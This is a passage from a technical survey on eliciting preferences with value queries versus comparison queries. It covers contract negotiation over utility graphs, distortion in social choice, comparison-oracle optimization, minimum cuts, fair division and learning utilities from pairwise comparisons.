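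| Type of graph | Issues in the cut set | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free: a few issues have many links, most have one or two | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Small-world: mostly links between neighbours, with a few long-distance ones | 4–5 | 142,336 |
| Random: any two issues are equally likely to have a link | 8–10 | 806,912 |

An exhaustive search would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ queries. The random graphs took 13 times as many queries as the scale-free ones with the same number of issues and links, so the arrangement of the links affects how many queries are needed.

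Robu and Klein expect real negotiations to look more like the scale-free graphs, because such graphs are common in web services, e-commerce and transport networks. This is suggestive at best, since a network of web pages may be scale-free even if the clauses someone cares about in a contract don't form a scale-free network. The experiments also didn't use any real preferences.

### Search cost and information

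The table shows how many times the search evaluates a contract, which is very different from how much the mediator needs to learn. With 50 issues and 50 known pairwise links, an agent's utility has 101 coefficients (a constant, one for each issue and one for each link). The mediator can find them with 101 value queries, by asking about the empty contract, the 50 contracts that contain only one issue and the 50 that contain only one linked pair. It can then calculate the value of any contract without asking the agent again.

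That is 202 questions for both agents together, compared with 60,669 evaluations for the scale-free graphs and 806,912 for the random ones. Even if the mediator knew that all interactions are pairwise but not which pairs interact, 1,276 questions to each agent would be enough. This search needs different amounts of computation for the three types of graph, but they all take the same number of questions to learn.

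If the agents are programs, the difference may hardly matter, because a program can evaluate 60,669 contracts very quickly. But a person who answered one question a minute for eight hours a day would need about 126 days to evaluate that many, and under two hours to answer 101 questions.

A mediator might prefer to search without learning everything, to protect the agents' privacy. With value queries, however, Robu and Klein's mediator learns both utilities completely, because its search goes through every setting of every linked pair. It learns as much as the auctioneer they contrast it with, who collects all the bidders' preferences at the start.

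The counts are not lower limits on computation either. A connected graph with 50 issues and 50 links contains exactly one loop. If the mediator fixes one issue on that loop, only trees remain, which have no loops. The mediator can then work inwards from the ends of the branches, noting the best choice for each issue under either setting of the next. Doing this for both settings of the fixed issue takes a few hundred small calculations.

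In *Combinatorial Auctions with Restricted Complements*, Abraham, Babaioff and colleagues (2018) use a more general version of this idea, based on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. If all the bidders' pairwise interactions lie on a known graph whose treewidth stays below some constant, an algorithm can find the best division in polynomial time.

Very large negotiations would need a method like this. Robu and Klein found that the cut set of a scale-free graph stays at about 2.5% of the issues, even when there are 10,000, and suggested that negotiations of this size may be tractable. But 2.5% of 10,000 is 250, and 250 yes/no issues have about 10⁷⁵ possible settings, and the basic procedure tries them all. A mediator could avoid this only by using the fact that each group touches just a few of the issues in the cut set. Robu and Klein completed negotiations with up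 to 200 issues, and used the formula to calculate how much work larger ones would take.

All of this depends on knowing the graph. Robu and La Poutré, in *Retrieving the Structure of Utility Graphs Used in Multi-Item Negotiation*, propose building it by collaborative filtering, which uses many people's preferences to guess one person's. If the graph lacks a link, the mediator may settle two issues separately when it should have considered them together, and the 101 questions would not reveal the mistake. The mediator can partly check the graph by asking each agent for the value of the proposed contract and comparing the answer with the prediction. A mismatch would show that the graph is missing something, though the graph could still be incomplete if the values match.

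### Why rankings cannot be added up

Robu and Klein also have a procedure for comparison queries. As before, the mediator chooses a cut set and considers every setting of it. For each group, it then uses comparisons to rank all possible settings from best to worst, separately for each agent. From the two rankings it works out the Pareto frontier, the settings that cannot be improved for one agent without making the other worse off. Finally, it combines the groups' frontiers and removes any complete contract that is worse for both agents than another.

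Their illustration of the middle step uses eight contracts, C₁ to C₈. Agent 0 ranks them 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 1, 7, 8, and agent 1 ranks them 6, 1, 4, 2, 5, 7, 3, 8. The mediator goes down agent 0's list and keeps a contract only if agent 1 prefers it to all those already on the frontier. It keeps C₃ because it is agent 0's favourite, and C₄ because agent 1 prefers it to C₃. It drops C₅ because both agents prefer C₄. It keeps C₆, agent 1's favourite, and drops everything below it on agent 0's list because both agents prefer C₆. The frontier is C₃, C₄ and C₆.

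The mediator cannot tell which of these three has the highest total utility. Suppose agent 0 values them at 10, 9 and 1, and agent 1 values them at 1, 9 and 10. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten doesn't change that agent's answer to any comparison, but it does change which contract is best:

| | C₃ | C₄ | C₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 10 + 1 = 11 | 9 + 9 = **18** | 1 + 10 = 11 |
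| Agent 0's utilities × 10 | 100 + 1 = **101** | 90 + 9 = 99 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Agent 1's utilities × 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 9 + 90 = 99 | 1 + 100 = **101** |

More comparisons would not help, because the agents would answer every one the same way in all three cases. To add the utilities, the mediator must know how large a step on one agent's scale is relative to a step on the other's, and an agent's comparisons between its own options don't provide this information.

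The missing information matters here because the agents can pay each other. With the original utilities, moving from C₃ to C₄ lowers agent 0's utility by only 1 and raises agent 1's by 8. If one unit of utility is worth a dollar to each of them, agent 1 could pay agent 0 $4 and both would be better off. C₃ is therefore on the frontier only if payments are ruled out.

In simulations with scale-free graphs of up to 100 issues, Robu and Klein found that comparisons took 4 to 5.5 times as many queries as values did. The two methods do different tasks, since the value queries find the contract with the highest total and the comparisons find only the frontier. The ratio should grow with the size of the groups. They estimate that the middle step takes about N(1 + 2 log₂ N) comparisons for a group with N possible settings, while asking both agents for all their values takes 2N queries. This gives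 a ratio of 4.5 for groups of four issues, 5.5 for groups of five and 10.5 for groups of ten.

Combining the groups can also take a lot of work. With values, the mediator adds up the best result from each group. With comparisons, it has to keep each group's whole frontier, because a setting that favours one agent in one group might be offset by a setting in another. Ten groups with three options each give 59,049 complete contracts for every setting of the cut set.

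### How much a few numbers help

Researchers on voting have studied how much total utility a group can lose by choosing an outcome from rankings alone. They use "distortion" to mean the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total utility to the total utility of the chosen outcome. If the agents' utilities can have any scale, distortion has no upper limit. Researchers therefore usually assume that each agent's utilities add up to 1 across the outcomes, so that no agent counts for more merely by having larger numbers.

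Even then the loss can be considerable. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two outcomes. Half the voters prefer a to b and half prefer b to a, so the rankings give no reason to choose either. Suppose the rule picks a. The voters who prefer a might be almost indifferent, with utilities of about ½ for each outcome, while the others have utilities of 1 for b and 0 for a. The total utility of b is then about three times that of a. With m outcomes and enough voters, any rule that uses only rankings and doesn't use chance can pick an outcome whose total utility is lower than the best by a factor that grows in proportion to m². A contract with 20 yes/no issues has over a million outcomes, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

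Much better guarantees are possible when preferences have certain structures. Anshelevich and colleagues report that when voters and outcomes are points in a space and each voter prefers nearer outcomes, one rule always chooses an outcome whose total distance from the voters is at most three times the minimum. The rule needs only the voters' rankings, not the positions of the points. This assumption about distance could suit an election in which voters prefer candidates close to their own views, but it is hard to see why preferences over the clauses of a lease would fit it.

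Adding a few value queries to the rankings also makes a large difference. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, assume that the questioner already has every agent's full ranking. The questioner asks for the value of an agent's favourite outcome, then uses binary search to find the lowest-ranked outcome worth at least a given fraction of that value. Repeating this with smaller fractions gives an approximate value for every outcome. With m outcomes, on the order of (log m)² value queries per agent are enough to choose one whose total value is within a constant factor of the best, with no assumption about the scale of the utilities. The answers need only be accurate to within a constant factor.

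For a contract with n yes/no issues, log₂ m is n, so this means on the order of n² value queries. Learning a 2-additive utility exactly takes about n²/2 queries. The method of Amanatidis and colleagues works for arbitrary interactions, but only because it is given the rankings, and nobody could rank the roughly 10¹⁵ possible contracts over 50 issues.

Comparisons can supply the missing scale if the agents compare contracts with sums of money. A mediator might ask, "Would you rather sign this contract, or have no contract and receive $500?" If the agent's utility is the contract's value in dollars plus any payment, each answer shows whether the contract is worth more than the sum offered. About 20 such comparisons are enough to find, to the nearest dollar, a value of up to roughly a million dollars. For 50 issues with 50 known links, and an empty contract worth nothing, about 2,000 of these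 questions per agent would replace the 100 remaining value queries. The mediator could then add the two agents' utilities, because both would be in dollars.

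## Finding the best outcome with comparisons alone

With only one person to satisfy, there are no utilities to add up, so the best outcome is the one that person ranks highest. For an arbitrary utility over twenty features, finding it by knockout tournament takes 1,048,575 comparisons. If the utility has some structure, a few answers can settle many other comparisons, and the questioner may find the best outcome while knowing little else about the utility.

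### Interactions that comparisons cannot show

Suppose that someone's utilities for two items, a and b, are one of the following:

| Outcome | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 1 | 1 |
| Only b | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2.5 | 4 |

Four value queries would show an interaction of −0.5 in one case and +1 in the other. Comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, because both columns rank the outcomes in the same order. This doesn't matter to someone who only has to choose among the four outcomes. But if the numbers are dollars and the person already has b, then a adds $0.50 in one case and $2 in the other, so whether a is worth buying for $1 depends on the interaction.

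The problem also arises with more than two items. A utility is supermodular if an item always adds at least as much to a larger bundle as to a smaller one inside it, so that items never act as substitutes. Chambers and Echenique (2009), in *Supermodularity and preferences*, call this a weak property, because a supermodular utility can represent many preferences. For example, if a person always strictly prefers having an extra item, we can represent their preferences by giving each bundle three times the utility of the next one down in their ranking. When neither of two bundles contains the other, their union ranks above both, so its utility is greater than the sum of theirs. This makes the utility supermodular, even if the person sees the items as substitutes.

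Some answers reveal an interaction. Suppose a tenant would rather have a gym than parking, but would rather have parking than a gym if the lease also allows weekend access. Without interactions, weekend access would add the same value to both leases and could not reverse the preference. If only pairs of clauses interact, the reversal shows that weekend access interacts more favourably with parking than with the gym, but not how large either interaction is.

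### Inferring answers instead of asking

Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, studied outcomes built from elements with unknown weights, where the value of an outcome is the sum of its elements' weights. Only some combinations are allowed. The elements might be roads, for example, and the allowed combinations the routes between two cities. The questioner can ask only which of two complete routes is better. (If every combination were allowed, n comparisons would be enough, each between one element and nothing at all.)

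For n elements and any family F of allowed combinations, they proved that O(n log² n · log|F|) comparisons are enough to find the best combination. |F| is the number of combinations in F, and the O means that the count grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. Since log₂|F| is at most n, the count grows at most slightly faster than n², even if there are exponentially many combinations. This holds if every answer is correct and the questioner can choose each comparison based on earlier answers.

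The method repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the remaining outcomes and sort it using comparisons.
2. Work out which other outcomes cannot be better than the best one in the sample.
3. Discard those outcomes.

Suppose the outcomes are teams of two, and each person contributes a fixed amount to any team. The sorted sample has {a, b} first, {a, c} second and {c, d} third. The last two teams both include c, so a must contribute more than d. Replacing a with d in the best team therefore gives a worse team, {b, d}, which the questioner can discard without asking about it. More generally, the questioner can discard an outcome if the best sampled outcome's lead over it is a sum of nonnegative multiples of the gaps between higher-ranked and lower-ranked outcomes in the sample.

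How large the sample must be depends on what Cohen-Addad and colleagues call the conic dimension. This is the length of the longest possible list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, in which the order of the earlier outcomes never implies that the next one is worse than the first. If the conic dimension is K, sorting a random sample of about 2K outcomes lets the questioner discard at least half of the remaining outcomes on average.

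The idea comes from *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017), which also shows why such a list must be short when every outcome is a string of n yes/no elements. A list of K + 1 outcomes has K gaps between neighbours. We can write each gap as n numbers, using 1 for an element gained, −1 for one lost and 0 for no change. There are 2^K ways to choose which gaps to add up. No two choices can give the same total, because the order of the earlier outcomes would then already imply one of the later comparisons, which the rule for the list forbids. Each total consists of n whole numbers between −K and K, so there are at most (2K + 1)^n possible totals. Therefore 2^K cannot exceed (2K + 1)^n, and K can grow only about as fast as n log n.

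The argument also works for features graded on a whole-number scale, but not for features that can take any real value. For the related problem of sorting points into two classes, *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) reports that comparisons greatly reduce the number of questions needed when the points have two real-valued coordinates, but do not reduce it in the worst case when they have three or more.

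### From separate weights to interactions

Cohen-Addad and colleagues consider only sums of separate weights, but their theorem can be extended to k-additive utilities if we treat every group of up to k features as a single element whose weight is the group's interaction. An outcome contains this element if it has all the features in the group. An outcome's utility is then a constant plus the weights of the elements it contains, and the constant cancels out of every comparison. Most combinations of elements are impossible. For example, a lease with both parking and weekend access must also contain the pair. The theorem still applies because it holds for any family of allowed combinations.

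With N elements and 2^n outcomes, the theorem gives O(N log² N · n) comparisons. For a fixed k, N grows about as fast as n^k, so the number of comparisons is polynomial in the number of features. With 20 features and k = 2, N is 210, the number of coefficients in a 2-additive utility (211) minus the constant.

The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, but the steps of the method give a rough estimate. For N = 210, the counting argument shows that the conic dimension is at most 2,592. Four rounds of sorting about 5,184 outcomes each leave, on average, at most 65,536 of the 1,048,576 outcomes, and a knockout tournament can then find the best of these. The total is about 300,000 comparisons, a little over a quarter of what a tournament among all the outcomes would take. With 50 features, the same calculation gives about 18 million comparisons, while a full tournament would take about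 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A better method or a tighter limit on the conic dimension could reduce these numbers.

The number of comparisons needed cannot fall below N, however. Suppose someone has answered only 209 comparisons about a utility with 210 unknown coefficients. Each answer depends on one weighted sum of the coefficients, the difference in utility between two outcomes. As with value queries, some change to the coefficients leaves all 209 sums the same. If that change is large enough and in the right direction, it makes a different outcome the best without altering any answer. Finding the best outcome can therefore take at least 210 comparisons, one fewer than the 211 value queries that would reveal the whole utility. If interactions of every size are possible, N is 2^n − 1, so this lower bound equals the number of comparisons in a full knockout tournament.

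Exact ties can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose that the 210 coefficients are whole numbers from −5 to 5, so there are at most 2,101 levels of utility. The questioner keeps one outcome from each level found so far and uses binary search to place a new outcome among them. Each search either finds a new level or produces a tie, and each tie gives an exact equation for the coefficients. The questioner can use these equations to place many other outcomes without asking about them. A method of this kind by Cohen-Addad and colleagues would rank all 1,048,576 outcomes with fewer than 28,000 comparisons. But the respondent must recognise exact ties, which people would probably find difficult.

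These counts exclude computing time. The sampling method has to check every remaining outcome in each round, which is infeasible when there are 10¹⁵. No method is likely to be fast in every case, because finding the best outcome is NP-hard even when all interactions are pairwise and known.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues also give a method that can be fast for some problems. It guesses the weights, computes the best outcome under that guess, and asks a short list of comparison queries. If every answer matches the guess, that outcome is proven best and the search ends. Otherwise, the wrong prediction rules out the guess along with many others, and the method tries again. The proof never needs more comparisons than the conic dimension minus one, but finding a suitable list may take exponential time.

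### The best split of a network

Suppose a company wants to divide its staff between two offices, leaving neither empty, so that people in different offices do as little joint work as possible. The employees are the nodes of a graph, and the link between each pair is weighted by how much work they do together. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, and its value is the total weight of the links between the groups. The company wants the minimum cut, which is the one with the lowest value. If xᵤ and xᵥ are 0 or 1 depending on which office two employees go to, a link of weight w between them adds w(xᵤ + xᵥ − 2xᵤxᵥ) to the value. The value of a cut is therefore a 2-additive function.

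Comparisons between cuts don't generally reveal the weights, even up to scale. Cohen-Addad and colleagues give an example with four nodes, where the links ad, bc, bd and cd have weights of 10, 100, 50 and 1. In one version, ab has a weight of 1,000.01 and ac has 999.99, and the other version swaps them. All seven cuts rank in the same order in both versions, so no number of comparisons can show whether a has the stronger link with b or with c. Both versions also have the same minimum cut, which separates d from the rest.

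If all links have the same weight, comparisons can reveal the whole network, apart from a few exceptions with two or three nodes. Moving a node v into a group lowers the value of the cut if more than half of v's links lead to that group. The questioner can add other nodes to the group one at a time and ask each time whether moving v into it would lower the cut's value. When the answer changes, the node just added must be linked to v.

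For networks with unequal weights, Cohen-Addad and colleagues could find the minimum cut with few comparisons, but in general their method might take exponential time. Fox and Woodruff (2026), in *Symmetric Submodular Minimization from Comparisons*, gave a polynomial-time method that uses O(n³) comparisons. It starts with the node that has the lowest cut value when separated from the rest, then repeatedly adds whichever node gives the growing group the lowest cut value. Any cut that separates the last two nodes added has a value at least as high as the starting node's cut. The method can therefore record the starting node's cut, merge the last two nodes into one, and repeat the process on the smaller network. At the end, it compares the recorded cuts to find the lowest. Earlier methods had to add or subtract cut values to choose the next node, but this one only has to find which value is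 lowest.

The questioner has to choose these comparisons adaptively. Cohen-Addad and colleagues show why with a network of two equal rings. Neighbours within a ring have links of weight 1, and each node has a much weaker link to a partner in the other ring. With 100 nodes, if the weak links have weight exactly 2/49, separating the two rings cuts the same total weight as isolating a single node. If the weak links are slightly lighter, separating the rings cuts less weight, and if they are slightly heavier, isolating a node does.

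Suppose the nodes are labeled at random, so the questioner doesn't know which nodes are in which ring. If the weight is extremely close to 2/49, a comparison can show whether it is above or below 2/49 only if one of the cuts separates at least 49 of the 50 pairs of partners. A comparison chosen in advance has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of including such a cut, so a fixed list would need more than 800 billion comparisons to have a 50% chance of containing a useful one. Fox and Woodruff's method needs about 167,000 comparisons for any network of this size.

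Value queries do not need to be adaptive here. The answers to a fixed list of 5,050 questions, covering every one-node and two-node cut, determine the weight of every link in any network of this size.

Fox and Woodruff proved that every method, even a randomized one, needs at least on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case. This bound is far below n³, so it is not clear how far the number of adaptive comparisons could fall.

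### Preferences with a single peak

The structure so far has been in the utility's numbers, but a ranking can also have structure. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, considers options ordered along a line, such as budget sizes. A person has single-peaked preferences if they have a favourite option and, of any two options on the same side of it, prefer the closer one.

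If the questioner knows the order of the options, binary search finds the favourite. The questioner asks about two neighbouring options near the middle, and the answer shows which half contains the favourite. With m options this takes at most log₂ m comparisons, rounded up, so ten are enough for 1,024 options.

The questioner can then rank the rest by working outwards. The next-best option is always one of the two nearest unranked options on either side of the peak, so one comparison settles which it is. A full ranking of 1,024 options takes at most 1,032 comparisons. Other kinds of knowledge about the options change the count:

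| What the questioner knows | Comparisons for a full ranking of 1,024 options |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the preferences | at least 8,770 |
| Another person's full ranking, single-peaked along the same unknown line | at most 4,090 |
| The order of the options | at most 1,032 |
| Their exact positions, and that the person ranks them by distance from a point on the line | at most 20 |

A small departure from the assumed structure can send the search in the wrong direction. Conitzer gives an example with eight candidates, numbered from left to right, and a very left-wing voter whose favourite is candidate 1. The voter is friends with candidate 5 and ranks candidate 5 fourth, just above candidate 4. The search first compares candidates 4 and 5. Because the voter prefers 5, the search continues among the candidates on the right and ends by naming candidate 5 as the favourite. The questioner can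 check a proposed ranking by asking about each pair of adjacent candidates in it, but this takes m − 1 more comparisons and loses most of the saving from knowing the candidates' positions.

### Dividing items fairly

Comparisons alone can't identify the division with the highest total utility for several people, but some standards of fairness depend only on how each person compares bundles. A division is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if anyone who envies another person's bundle would stop envying it once some single item was removed. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* how to find such a division of m items among n people with O(n⁸ log m) comparisons, if the items don't interact. For a fixed number of people, no method can make the number of comparisons grow more slowly than logarithmically in m.

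The factor n⁸ is a serious drawback in practice. The paper's example is a real inheritance with about 1,400 items and ten siblings, for which n⁸ is 100 million. The siblings could instead each rank all the items, using about 134,000 comparisons in total, and then take turns choosing, which also guarantees envy-freeness up to one item.

Yamagata and Sumita (2026), in *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries*, allow arbitrary interactions between items, as long as extra items never make a bundle worse and everyone has the same preferences. Their method takes O(n log n · log(m/n)) comparisons. It also identifies an item in each bundle whose removal would end any envy of that bundle. Without a list of these items, comparisons may not be enough to verify that a proposed division is fair if people who are indifferent can give either answer.

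In *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured how much less fair a division of chores can be when the questioner doesn't know the costs. They judged fairness by each person's maximin share, which is the cost of the highest-cost bundle when that person divides the chores as evenly as possible into one bundle per participant. They constructed two sets of costs that produce identical answers to every comparison but require different divisions. In the worst case, the missing information raises someone's cost relative to their maximin share by a factor of at least 31/30 and at most 13/11 (about 3% to 18%).

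## Predicting comparisons from randomly drawn examples

The methods in the last section choose which outcomes to ask about. A shop that wants to know which bundles its customers prefer may instead have to learn from whatever bundles come up, and it may only need to predict most choices correctly, without finding the best bundle. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) studies this problem. Among the settings with error-free answers, this is the closest to training a reward model.

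The learner receives outcomes drawn at random from a fixed distribution that it doesn't know. It can ask which of any two drawn outcomes is better, but never sees their utilities. It must then predict the answers for new pairs from the same distribution. It may fail with a small probability δ, because the sample may be too unrepresentative to learn from. Otherwise, it must be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new pairs.

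This requirement is too strict for some classes of utility, so the definition also allows a separation factor α. A wrong prediction then counts as an error only if one outcome is worth at least α times as much as the other. Every mistake counts when α is 1, but when α is 3, the learner could be wrong about every pair whose utilities differ by less than a factor of 3 and none of those mistakes would count.

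### The landmark algorithm

The algorithm relies on a rough score. Suppose we can give each feature a weight so that the total weight of an outcome's features, raised to some fixed power p, is never below the outcome's utility U and never more than α times as high. If outcome B is worth more than α times as much as outcome A, then

score(A)^p ≤ α × U(A) < U(B) ≤ score(B)^p

so B also has the higher score. The learner doesn't know the weights, only that suitable ones exist. It proceeds as follows.

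1. It sets aside a random sample of the drawn outcomes as landmarks and sorts them with comparisons. For ε and δ of 5%, it uses 240 landmarks.
2. It places every other drawn outcome among the landmarks by binary search, which takes at most eight comparisons each.
3. For each pair of landmarks, it looks for a linear separator: a set of weights and a threshold that put every drawn outcome up to the lower landmark below the threshold, and every one from the higher landmark upwards above it. Outcomes between the two landmarks play no part.
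4. It keeps the separators that fit perfectly, then discards any whose pair of landmarks encloses another pair with a kept separator.
5. To compare two new outcomes, it looks for a remaining separator that puts them on opposite sides of its threshold, and predicts that the one above is better.

Without values, the learner cannot tell whether two landmarks differ by a factor of α, so it tries every pair. If two landmarks do differ by that much, step 3 must succeed, because the rough score itself is a separator. The landmarks are also dense enough that nearly every new pair differing by a factor of α has, between its two members, two landmarks that also differ by that factor.

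Step 4 is there because a separator fitted to two distant landmarks may reverse the order of outcomes between them. If a suitable pair of landmarks lies between two new outcomes, any wider pair that encloses both outcomes also encloses the suitable pair, so the learner has already discarded the wider pair's separator.

Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm needs about n/ε³ examples. Fitting a separator's n weights takes about n examples divided by the error rate we can tolerate. That rate is about ε³, because there are on the order of 1/ε² pairs of landmarks and their separators' combined error must stay below ε.

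### When only small groups interact

If the learner again counts each group of up to k features as one feature, the score matches a k-additive utility exactly, apart from a constant, and the learner needs no separation factor. It also needs separators only for neighbouring landmarks, which reduces the number of examples to about n^k/ε².

The same holds for the cuts of a network with n nodes, using about n²/ε² examples. The learner may never be able to work out the weights of the links from comparisons, but it can predict nearly all comparisons without them.

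The outcomes are random, but the landmark algorithm still chooses which of them to compare. This choice matters greatly for an exact ranking. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) considers objects that a person ranks by their distance from some point in a d-dimensional space. Ranking N such objects exactly takes on the order of d log N well-chosen comparisons on average, but almost all the possible pairs if the pairs are picked at random.

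A learner that can tolerate a few errors has much less need to choose which comparisons to ask about. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) point out in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that each answer shows whether a weighted sum of feature differences is positive. Learning from random pairs therefore means fitting one linear separator. If the answers are error-free, learning m weights to an error rate of ε takes about m/ε comparisons. A 2-additive utility over 20 features has 210 weights, so reaching a 5% error rate takes about 4,200 comparisons if the constant factor is 1.

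Seeing the values of random examples would hardly reduce this number. A learner who sees values can work out the utility of a new outcome unless it depends on a combination of coefficients that the earlier examples left open. Seeing that outcome's value then settles one more combination, so this can happen at most 211 times for a utility with 211 coefficients. If the examples come in random order, the chance that it happens on the next one falls to 5% after 4,219 examples. Value queries have the advantage when the questioner can choose the outcomes, because 211 well-chosen queries determine the whole utility.

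### When no items are complements

The other main results concern three classes of utilities that rule out complements. Under submodular utilities, items add less to larger bundles. XOS utilities are the maximum of several sums. For example, a traveller might add up the values of the attractions at each destination and visit only the destination with the highest total. Under subadditive utilities, a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. Every submodular utility is XOS, and every XOS utility is subadditive.

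For submodular and XOS utilities, the landmark algorithm achieves a separation factor of about √n, and for subadditive ones a factor of about √n × log n. The factor depends on how closely a simple score can approximate the utility. The company that needs only one radio licence, for example, values any non-empty bundle at 1. If every licence has a weight of 1, the square root of the score is the square root of the number of licences in the bundle, which lies between 1 and √n. With 100 features, the guarantee covers only pairs in which one outcome is worth at least ten times as much as the other.

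XOS utilities can be this hard to predict. The following example simplifies a construction from *Learning Valuation Functions* (Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, 2011). Suppose there are 10,000 holiday vouchers, and we draw 10,000 random lists of 100 vouchers each. Very probably, no two lists share more than 11 vouchers. We toss a coin for each list to decide whether it is real, meaning that some resort accepts exactly those vouchers at $1 each. A traveller can use vouchers at one resort or sell them all for 11 cents each.

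The vouchers on a real list are worth $100 to the traveller, and those on a fake list are worth $11. A learner who has seen 1,000 of the lists can't tell which of the other 9,000 are real, even if it knows the exact values of those it has seen. It will get about a fifth of random pairs wrong, and in each of those pairs one bundle is worth nine times as much as the other.

As the number of items n grows, the number of lists can grow faster than any polynomial in n, and the ratio between real and fake lists grows almost as fast as √n. Balcan, Vitercik and White use this construction to show that no learner with polynomially many examples can do much better than √n for XOS utilities.

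For submodular utilities, their lower limit is roughly n^(1/3), so the best possible factor is between n^(1/3) and √n. This limit relies on a family of utilities from Balcan and Harvey's *Submodular Functions* (2010), in which many sets of n^(1/3) items can each have a high or a low value independently of the others. Balcan and Harvey proved that this family remains hard to learn even if the learner knows the distribution and can ask for the value of any outcome.

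This limit matters only for enormous problems. The low value in the construction is eight times a logarithm, so for a learner with n examples, it falls below the high value only when there are more than about nine million features. With a billion features, the two values differ by a factor of 3.8, while √n is over 31,000. For realistic numbers of features, submodular utilities may be much easier to predict than either figure suggests.

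More structure brings the separation factor down:

- If every item still adds at least 80% of its stand-alone value when the buyer has everything else, the sum of the stand-alone values overestimates a bundle by at most 25%, and the factor is 1.25.
- If an XOS utility is the maximum of only R sums, the learner can reach a factor of √R by treating pairs of items as features, at the cost of about n²/ε³ examples. For a traveller with ten possible destinations, the factor is about 3.2.
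- If a bundle's value is the total area that its items cover, as with a set of sensors, the factor is 1 + ε. This takes about n³/ε⁵ examples.

### What the missing values cost

Balcan and Harvey's method for submodular utilities learns from outcomes labelled with their values. It estimates most utilities to within a factor of √(n + 1), and two estimates this accurate put any pair that differs by more than that factor in the right order. Losing the values therefore makes almost no difference to which pairs the learner can predict. The known methods differ in how many examples they need, as the table shows (ignoring constants and logarithms):

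| Class of utility | Separation factor, with values or comparisons | Examples with values | Examples with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-additive | 1 | n^k/ε | n^k/ε² with landmarks, n^k/ε with random pairs |
| Submodular | √n | n/ε | n/ε³ |
| XOS | √n | n/ε | n/ε³ |
| Subadditive | √n × log n | n/ε | n/ε³ |

Halving the error rate doubles the number of examples sufficient for learning from values, but multiplies it by eight for the landmark algorithm. For 50 features and an error rate of 5%, Balcan and Harvey's formula gives about 580,000 examples, while the landmark algorithm's formula gives about 800 million if its constant factor is 1. These numbers are sufficient, but a better method might need far fewer comparisons.

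Comparisons are harder to learn from because they lack a scale, not because each answer is only one bit. Balcan, Constantin and colleagues studied a learner who quotes a price for each random bundle and sees only whether the customer buys it. If the learner draws its prices at random from a list that rises by a fixed percentage at each step, it can get within almost the same factors as when it sees the values. The number of examples again grows with 1/ε, multiplied by the logarithm of the highest possible value. The learner can use all the answers to fit a single separator because a price is the same number for every bundle, whereas landmarks have unknown values and require a separator for each pair.

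Values have a larger known advantage when all combinations of features are equally likely. For submodular utilities between 0 and 1, Balcan, Vitercik and White report that the number of examples with values needs to grow only with log n, for a fixed average error. Their own method for comparisons covers pairs whose utilities differ by at least a fixed amount, and the number of examples it needs grows as a power of n. For a difference of 0.1 and an error rate of 10%, their formula gives an exponent of more than 100,000, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

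### Close pairs, wrong answers and rare outcomes

A guarantee that applies only to pairs whose utilities differ by a given factor may cover hardly any pairs. Balcan and Harvey considered submodular utilities in which no feature adds more than 1 and each feature appears independently of the others. If the average utility is high enough, nearly all outcomes have utilities between one third and five thirds of that average, so almost no two differ by more than a factor of five. With more than 25 features, √n exceeds five, and a learner that tossed a coin for every pair would meet the √n guarantee.

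The difficulty remains if we measure the average error instead. According to *Representation, Approximation and Learning of Submodular Functions Using Low-rank Decision Trees* (2013), Balcan and Harvey's lower bound also implies that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a nontrivial bound on the average error for submodular utilities over arbitrary distributions, even when it is given values.

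The landmark algorithm also depends on error-free answers. It keeps only separators that fit every example, so one wrong answer can make it discard a good separator. Ge and colleagues studied noisy answers for linear utilities, which include k-additive ones if each group is treated as a feature. They assume that people make more mistakes when two outcomes are closer in utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and they judge predictions against the true utility.

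In the worst case, the number of comparisons then grows exponentially with 1/ε. The difficult distributions consist of near-ties. If people choose the better outcome 50.1% of the time, it takes hundreds of thousands of answers to be reasonably sure which outcome is better. Ge and colleagues also proved that a polynomial number is enough if the outcomes are spread smoothly enough that near-ties are rare. This result requires features that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover yes/no features.

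Even if every answer is correct, the learner may miss the best outcome, as in the grid auction. If all 1,048,576 outcomes over 20 features are equally likely to be drawn, a learner with a 1% error rate could be wrong about every pair that includes any of more than 5,000 outcomes, possibly including the best one. Cohen-Addad and colleagues avoid this by choosing comparisons that rule out every rival to the best outcome. Training a policy to maximise a reward model's scores may lead it to produce outcomes that random examples rarely include.

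A learner may also predict comparisons well while knowing little about the utility itself. Ge and colleagues give an example in which one outcome in every pair has more of every desirable feature. The learner can predict every answer, but even error-free answers give it no way to learn how much one feature matters relative to another. If a shop's customers have only chosen between a basic hamper and one with more of everything, the shop cannot predict whether they would give up the wine for more cheese.

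## Asking people about the goals of heart transplantation

The shop could learn how its customers trade wine against cheese by choosing which hampers to offer them. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) chose their questions this way to find out what people want from the system that decides who receives a donor heart.

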